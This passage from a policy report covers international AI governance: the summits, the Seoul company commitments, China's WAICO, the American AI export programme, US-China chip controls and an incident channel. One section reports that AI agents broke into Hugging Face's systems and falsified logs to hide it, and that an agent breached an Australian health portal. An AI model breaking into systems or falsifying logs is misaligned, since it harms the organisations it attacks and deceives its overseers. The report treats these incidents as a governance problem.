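France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025. The Paris statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, contained no risk thresholds. China was among the 58 countries that signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Washington gave no detailed reason, but it seems to have disliked the statement's direction. Vice President Vance's speech at the summit opposed heavy regulation and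 warned against working with authoritarian governments. Much of the attention went to investment, including €109 billion of planned private investment in France.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Delegates came from more than 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The United States endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. American officials also used the summit to promote US chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI.

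Competition only partly explains the change of agenda. France and India both wanted investment, and a wider membership favoured access over safety, as it did at the UN. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, treated the wider participation as a sign of growing international engagement. But wider participation also made a narrow agreement on dangerous models harder to reach. In *Do AI summits work?* (2026), Chatham House expected little progress on governance in New Delhi and saw more promise in smaller and regional meetings.

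The wider guest list did not give everyone a voice either. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* criticised organisers for putting civil society groups in out-of-the-way rooms on the last day. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, where high costs may keep many of the same groups away.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

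Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would test for that risk and stay below the threshold. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. Taken literally, this promise would limit the race more directly than any of the international texts. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

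By early 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to a count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. None of the three Chinese companies had published one. Publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow it closely. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

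OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm the risk had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. Even with those conditions, the clause lets the least careful competitor affect everyone else's precautions.

A little over half of the companies published on time. The promise to stop has not been publicly tested, because no signatory is known to have abandoned a model for crossing its threshold.

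### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, which did not include China.

The institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then its members had tested models together, including AI agents, and worked on making their results comparable. This work is useful for any agreement that depends on testing, although the members cannot compel developers to do anything.

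The American centre also took on a competitive role. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but they also gave foreign customers a reason to choose American models.

### China's plan and its organisation

In July 2025, three days after the White House published "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its 13 points cover infrastructure, open-source development, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries. The plan supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It is not binding and does not limit the computing power that China or its companies may use.

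Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. For a year no country announced that it would join, and then 29 signed the founding agreement together on 16 July 2026, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*. Eight more followed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories.

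Anna Sytnik's Kommersant article *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) examines the agreement's terms. Sytnik writes from a member state and sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but she is fairly critical. Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the council. The council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, so if all 38 members voted, 26 could outvote China. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and aims to coordinate standards, train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need AI with suppliers.

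China is likely to have more influence than its single vote gives it. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the agreement's official keeper. With the council's approval, the organisation may accept donations from states, companies and individuals, but the agreement does not cap any donor's share or require a public list of donors. It also does not provide for a permanent, independent scientific body or compulsory arbitration of disputes.

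WAICO's legal status was still unsettled in late 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry described China as the first country to ratify, according to Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the starting date for both the agreement and Russia's own decree, so it is unclear whether the treaty is in force. Members still met in Beijing, at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* described as the organisation's first summit. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics, criticised technological restrictions and condemned American and Israeli military use of AI, which lies outside WAICO's remit.

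Other governments' responses varied:

- UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's earlier governance proposals, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.
- No G7 or EU country joined.
- India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out, although they belong to BRICS or have close ties to it.
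- Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September.

The United States reacted most strongly. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among trusted partners. Sytnik reports that American officials drafted a warning that members could lose their place if they also joined a competing Chinese system, though the draft did not establish a procedure for expelling them. Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then WAICO, may be the first test of whether the United States would act on that warning.

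### The American export programme

President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell "full-stack" packages, meaning everything from chips to finished applications, to allies and partners (the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025)). The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's new term for AI.

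Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains the terms. A group of companies, or consortium, must offer five layers:

- chips, servers and related infrastructure;
- systems for preparing data;
- AI models;
- security measures;
- applications for uses such as health or education.

Foreign companies can take part unless they are in China or another "country of concern", or controlled by owners from one. The department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, is of US origin. Each consortium must name a target country or region and identify its foreign competitors there. A proposal has a better chance if American involvement could stop a customer from buying Chinese technology.

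Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer of 2026. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia, which are led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and the chosen companies will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Salesforce's package, for example, offers AI agents that run on the company's American cloud and use its own and other developers' models. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for support for single deals without offering every layer.

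The programme does not seem to have led to any sales yet. The closest deal is an agreement with Qatar that the Commerce Department announced separately on 23 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the government will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 200,000 going to American companies' data centres in Qatar and up to 100,000 to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The buyers must meet rules on physical and remote access and check their own customers, and American officials will monitor compliance.

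Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The Qatar agreement does not rebut this criticism, because a rich country that wants American chips needs little persuasion. A better test would be a sale to a government that would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier.

### Users, standards and votes

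The two offers differ in almost every respect.

| | China's WAICO | American export programme |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty organisation | Catalogue of commercial packages |
| Main benefits | Training, joint projects, coordination of standards | Chips, models, security and applications |
| Formal say for partner governments | One vote each | None in the programme itself |
| Main conditions | Civilian use only | Export controls and security requirements |
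| Progress by early December 2026 | 38 signatories; China and Russia have approved the agreement | 33 consortia; no known sale |

The American offer is much stronger in hardware. At the Shanghai conference in July, China promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years. If the 134 members of the Group of 77 shared them equally, each would get about seven places a year. China also promised to deploy its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries. Both are useful, but neither can replace a data centre, and China's shortage of advanced chips limits how many it can export.

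China's advantage is its open-weight models, which a government can keep using after a political quarrel. Foreign governments can lose access to American models. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reported, and Anthropic had to restrict foreign access. But large open-weight models still need powerful chips, and the best ones are American. Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented at the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for ordinary computers.

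China has the better position in formal standards. At the ITU, Chinese experts lead a new group on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Stokel-Walker quotes Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU security group, as regretting that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while China has planned and organised its work there. The United States can still set standards through the market. For example, a hospital that builds its records system around an American package will tend to buy compatible products. Such standards may spread faster than the ITU's, but they depend on sales the export programme has yet to make.

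WAICO's signatories hold about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, which could matter when the Assembly reviews the scientific panel and the Dialogue in 2027. There is little sign that they will vote together. Seven of the eleven BRICS countries signed the agreement, but the group's September declaration welcomed China's AI conference without mentioning WAICO. Many governments want American AI technology, but only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN panel's members.

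### Do smaller states gain from the rivalry?

Rival institutions may give smaller states more choice and, eventually, more rules. According to aicentral, a June 2026 study compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda. WAICO does, so many members may have joined more for this focus, which other forums neglect, than to support Beijing.

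Membership patterns support this view. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar joined at the start, and Vietnam and Brunei followed, but Thailand and the Philippines did not join. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, written before Vietnam and Brunei signed, attributed the early split to different development needs and technology partnerships rather than a clear division between blocs. The second phase of the American programme could also help, since it might let a government buy chips without taking a whole American package.

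The choice may not last. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes American pressure on countries to pick a side. In November the United States also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it considered the risk of diversion too high. American-owned companies there are exempt if they report what they do (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A Malaysian company therefore faces a licence requirement that an American competitor in the same city can avoid. This gives Malaysia more American data centres to choose from but makes it harder to build its own.

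The case that these efforts have produced more rules is weaker. WAICO has not issued any, and the summit declarations are voluntary. The strictest rules come from the American chip agreements, because Washington can refuse or withdraw an export licence. These rules protect American technology from rivals but do little for people in Qatar or Malaysia whom an AI system treats unfairly.

As in Africa, the gains will probably go mostly to governments with something to bargain with. The others would get a vote in China's proposed organisation in Shanghai and some training places, which is more than most had before.

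### The four questions

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. China also signed the Paris summit's statement, which the United States refused to sign, and the United States later endorsed the New Delhi text. Neither country has joined the other's project. China's proposed world AI organisation is open to all states, but American rules exclude Chinese companies from the US AI export programme.

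The summits touched on the race most directly in Seoul, where companies promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous. The American programme aims to export more chips and models. WAICO covers standards and access, but it does not limit training or the pace of development, and it excludes military AI.

Governments created testing institutes largely in response to the first summits, and several companies published safety frameworks because they had promised to. No state is known to have slowed AI development because of a summit or WAICO. Washington's draft warning suggests that WAICO has affected American diplomacy as a competitor rather than as a source of rules.

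Competition has changed governance more here than in any earlier case. It helped push safety down the summits' agenda and gave the American testing institute a competitive role. It also shaped China's organisation and the American programme from the start. Both governments use their projects to gain an advantage, although many of the countries that accept their offers may benefit too.

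## The United States and China: chip controls, domestic rules and the incident channel

The United States and China lead the AI race, so a framework that leaves their conduct unchanged can do little to slow it. Their dealings mix competition with cooperation. On 19 November 2026, the day new American limits on China's access to computing power took effect, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to work together on AI. Both governments also regulate AI at home, but mostly in ways that don't hold back their leading developers.

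### American policy and the chip controls

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for faster innovation, more infrastructure and stronger American influence abroad. It tells federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres and consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. It also supports research on controlling AI systems and government tests of frontier models for national-security risks. To protect the American lead, it calls for technology that would reveal the location of exported chips.

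The chip controls affect China most directly, and since 2025 Washington has both loosened and tightened them.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Drops the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break American law |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the Nvidia H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal |
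| May 2026 | Confirms that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they are based outside China |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Under the January change, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller must certify that enough chips remain available in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips bound for China. Chips made abroad therefore have to enter the United States first, where they would presumably face a 25 percent import tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. The government would therefore earn money from sales to its main rival, which would be unlikely if it cared only about winning the race.

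The November rule closed a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. They could not buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo, but it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. Data centres that already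 serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold is low by frontier standards. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, an optimistic rate for an H100, 750 chips would need about five months to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to run or adapt models, but it would struggle to train a leading one this way.

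The rule may face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the controls, had earlier advised that they did not cover renting out computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

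American officials disagreed about the rule as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of a split within the government. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more wary. Bessent also leads the AI safety talks with China, so the Treasury is in charge of both the tighter controls and the cooperation.

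### China's chips, minerals and open models

China wants to stop depending on American chips. In 2024 it set up its third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success, but weak orders are consistent with Beijing's advice to its companies to hold off on buying.

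Trump has acknowledged the main argument against the controls, that China will make its own chips if the United States doesn't sell it any. The controls may well limit what Chinese developers can train now while guaranteeing Huawei customers later. Which effect will matter more depends on how quickly China can learn to make advanced chips, which neither government can know yet.

China has its own export controls to bargain with. It suspended restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026 while Washington eased some chip controls, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. Trade bargaining has therefore changed the chip controls, which no international AI framework has done.

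Open-weight models help China compete despite its shortage of chips, because foreign customers supply the computing power. American officials see this as a threat. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for AI-based attacks, and Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

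### China's rules at home

China began regulating AI earlier than most countries, while it was trying to catch up with the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led the work, and its main rules bind companies.

| In force since | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms; let users turn off personal recommendations |
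| January 2023 | Synthetic images, voices and text | Check users' identities; label content that could mislead |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Use lawful training data; keep out banned content; pass a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI content | Add visible labels and hidden marks in the file; platforms must check for them |

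China requires developers to get training data from lawful sources, respect copyright and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. Official technical guidance from February 2024 told them to reject any source if more than 5 percent of a sample was illegal or harmful. Much of this serves political control, since "illegal" includes content that the Communist Party considers subversive, and chatbots must uphold "core socialist values".

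The 2023 rules also show how the race affected Chinese regulation. The draft published that April required developers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, but the final version, three months later, asked them to take effective steps to improve the data. It also exempted companies and laboratories that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size for its own use without the approval that a public chatbot needs. Regulators seem to have wanted to control what citizens see without slowing the laboratories.

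China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers more of the risks that worry safety researchers, but it consists of recommendations and sets no limit on training. Version 3.0, which the authorities released on 14 September 2026, updates the classification of risks and gives advice on technical and regulatory responses (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). A foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that China takes seriously both the risks inherent in AI and the secondary risks from its use.

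### American federal and state rules

The United States has no general federal law on AI. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that two bills by Senator Mark Kelly on human responsibility for military AI had not passed by late November 2026.

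States have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is due to take effect in 2027.

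The administration sees such laws as a handicap in the race. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had been less willing to override the states. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Washington intervenes when it sees a security risk. Its export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 interfered with the company's business more than California's law has. Federal policy is lenient towards AI companies at home but strict about who else can use their products.

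Companies and officials often argue that the United States should not regulate AI because China would pull ahead. Chinese developers have had to register algorithms and pass security assessments for years, yet they are only months behind their American competitors, which weakens the argument. It could still be right, because nobody knows how close they would be without the rules, and the rules mostly apply when a product reaches the public. A law that limited training itself would test the argument harder, but neither country has one.

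### The AI agents that broke out

In 2026, break-ins by AI agents went from a theoretical danger to a diplomatic problem. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The agents also got into US government web pages, and reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

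The victims in these cases were American companies, American agencies or a US ally. An agent that entered a Chinese power company's network could be much more dangerous. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and perhaps falsified logs, just as they would in a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his view that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction".

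A message through such a channel would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker would make the same claim. The message would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion, with the agent's records and an offer to shut the agent down. The American government would first have to know about the incident. In Australia's case, the breach happened in June and the government learned of it only in September, according to the magazine Information Age.

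### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks began before most of these incidents became public. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The two sides described the wider summit differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, wrote in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine.

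The first official exchange on AI took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent focused there on creating an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

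The two texts are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout, as the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The difference has no practical effect, but it is a small reason to be cautious about relying on one side's account of what both agreed.

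Bessent set out the American approach in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Five days later the Commerce Department released the chip rule that Bessent's department had helped write.

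Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good but said it needed careful watching.

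Bessent gave the most specific account of the meeting on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump announced separately that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". According to Frudd, he also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

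### What the two governments have left open

By late November neither government had published an explanation of how the incident channel would work. The first gap is what counts as an incident. Specialists have proposed several triggers:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
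- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face and Australian breaches if they had happened in China, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold would produce more calls and give officials practice before a crisis, but it would also make each government disclose more of its companies' failures. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. Stolen models are a difficult case because Washington accuses Chinese entities of stealing them and is unlikely to treat a theft as an accident.

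It is also unclear who would answer messages on the incident channel. Triolo thinks each country needs technical staff for this, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. Sisson argues that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. Both governments would also need rules requiring companies to report incidents to them first. Neither California's law nor China's reporting rule was designed to alert a foreign government. California's law sends reports to a state office, and since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

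Neither government has publicly committed to do anything after a call. Either could report an incident and then refuse to share records, stop the agent or help repair the damage.

The military promise is even less settled. It does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its content depends on Bessent's television interview. He first said humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every drone that picks a target. Later he said "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A commander could satisfy that version by approving an attack and leaving the rest to autonomous weapons.

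Biden and Xi set a precedent for putting a similar promise on record in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). That promise was easier to give because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, whereas both want autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to use AI to act faster than its enemies. Liao supports the leaders' position but thinks clear limits are needed, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

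TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that nobody has explained how either country would check the other's compliance. The UN talks on autonomous weapons face the same problem.

### Why a narrow deal was possible

Trump rejected global rules and accepted bilateral guardrails with China within two days. The two positions are more consistent than they sound, because the bilateral deal gives no other country a vote, creates no institution that could later expand its powers, and lets the AI race continue. Asked how Washington could cooperate with China on military AI and still win, Bessent said these were "two very different" matters and that the United States must stay ahead.

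The incident channel also solves an easier problem than a limit on AI development would. In the payoff example, a state could gain by rushing while its rival kept the rule. But neither state gains when the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so, as with Cold War hotlines, each has a reason to use the channel even if it distrusts the other on everything else.

Chan adds a political explanation, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks. This explanation concerns a wide gap, but it is compatible with the usual argument about race dynamics, that a narrow gap makes states careless. If Chan is right, support for the talks could weaken if Chinese models caught up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the size of the gap matters, arguing that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and is therefore reluctant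 to accept limits that would preserve the American lead.

Pressure at home may have contributed to Trump's announcement. WGCU reported that it came soon after midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited data-centre growth, and after technology outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director. The trade truce gave both leaders another reason to announce something cooperative. It expires on 10 January 2027, and the mutual tariff cuts they had discussed were not ready.

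### Did the wider frameworks help?

The UN, OECD and European frameworks played no visible part in the agreement. The dialogue grew out of a summit in May and trade talks in September, both held before the Security Council met. The announcements of 25 September do not refer to any international text.

International frameworks may have had a weaker influence on the military understanding. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and almost every framework calls for human oversight, so their leaders had a familiar phrase to use. But the 2024 nuclear promise, which the two governments negotiated directly, is a closer model.

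The frameworks could now become more useful. The OECD has already proposed a definition of an AI incident, and the EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious ones. American and Chinese officials could borrow from both, but neither government has announced that it will. China still presents the UN as the main channel. When a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China upholds the UN's role and also wants to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing can easily hold both positions because neither the UN nor the dialogue limits its developers.

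### Supporters, sceptics and the Miami summit

Supporters mostly defend the deal as a beginning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says the working groups matter because they could make stability less dependent on the two leaders (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Trump has two years left in office, so an arrangement that depended only on his friendship with Xi would not last long.

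Some analysts doubt that the talks will change the competition. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that summits would not alter America's choice to compete with China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade scholar Cui Fan thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent's own remarks support that reading. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

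The history of military hotlines is a more practical reason for doubt. Beijing suspended one with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China cut the line when tension was high, which is when an AI incident would be most dangerous. Triolo believes the AI channel could stay useful in such periods if both sides can protect the sensitive information they share. Keeping it technical and separate from other disputes would probably help, although its origin in the trade talks suggests it may not stay separate.

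The military side has made slow progress. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, but the memorandum both governments promised in September was still unfinished in early December. Differing views within the American administration had delayed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

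Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Tariffs and the trade truce will probably take up much of their time, and they have not promised an AI text. The United States, as this year's host, has left out the heads of the IMF, the World Bank and other international organisations (Sega's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*). Any agreement on AI there is therefore more likely to come from the two presidents than from the wider group. A published definition of an incident, or a written version of the military promise, would be progress.

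U.S.-China relations may become harder to manage after January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls. Beijing could respond by restricting mineral exports again or by leaving the AI talks, which it could suspend with little harm to itself.

### The four questions

The United States and China have both accepted the bilateral dialogue and the incident channel, but neither has accepted a binding international framework. Washington rejects wider rules, while Beijing supports a larger UN role that would not oblige it to slow down.

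The agreements do little to limit the race. They cover accidents and, by Bessent's account, the human role in major military operations, but not chips, model training or the pace of development. Each country's domestic rules mainly govern what its own companies offer to the public or have to disclose.

The agreements have led officials to meet and talk, but there is no public record of either side using the channel, changing a weapon or delaying a model. The November chip rule took effect on schedule. Trade bargaining and security fears have changed American controls far more than any AI safety commitment has.

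The danger of misunderstanding gave the two governments a reason to make the deal, but competition kept it narrow and has probably slowed work on its details. Both sides agreed to cooperate on the understanding that the race would continue, and so far they have deliberately kept that cooperation separate from it. A written, verifiable promise on military decisions would be the first sign of a constraint on the race.

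## The British proposal for a Manchester Compact

Britain wants the largest economies to go further than the narrow deal between the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which the G20 countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI even as it helps to build its own successors. The compact starts from how quickly companies are developing AI, which is much closer to what the United States and China compete over than how people use AI, where the older frameworks mostly start. Britain has not published a draft, so any judgement of the compact is partly a guess.

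### Four guardrails and a timetable

Burnham presented the plan to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
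- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three guardrails resemble duties in the Hiroshima code and the EU's AI Act, but Burnham warned of a different danger, "recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops better AI with little or no human involvement. Such AI could be dangerous while still inside the company that built it, before most of the Act's duties apply. The fourth guardrail is closer to a goal than a rule.

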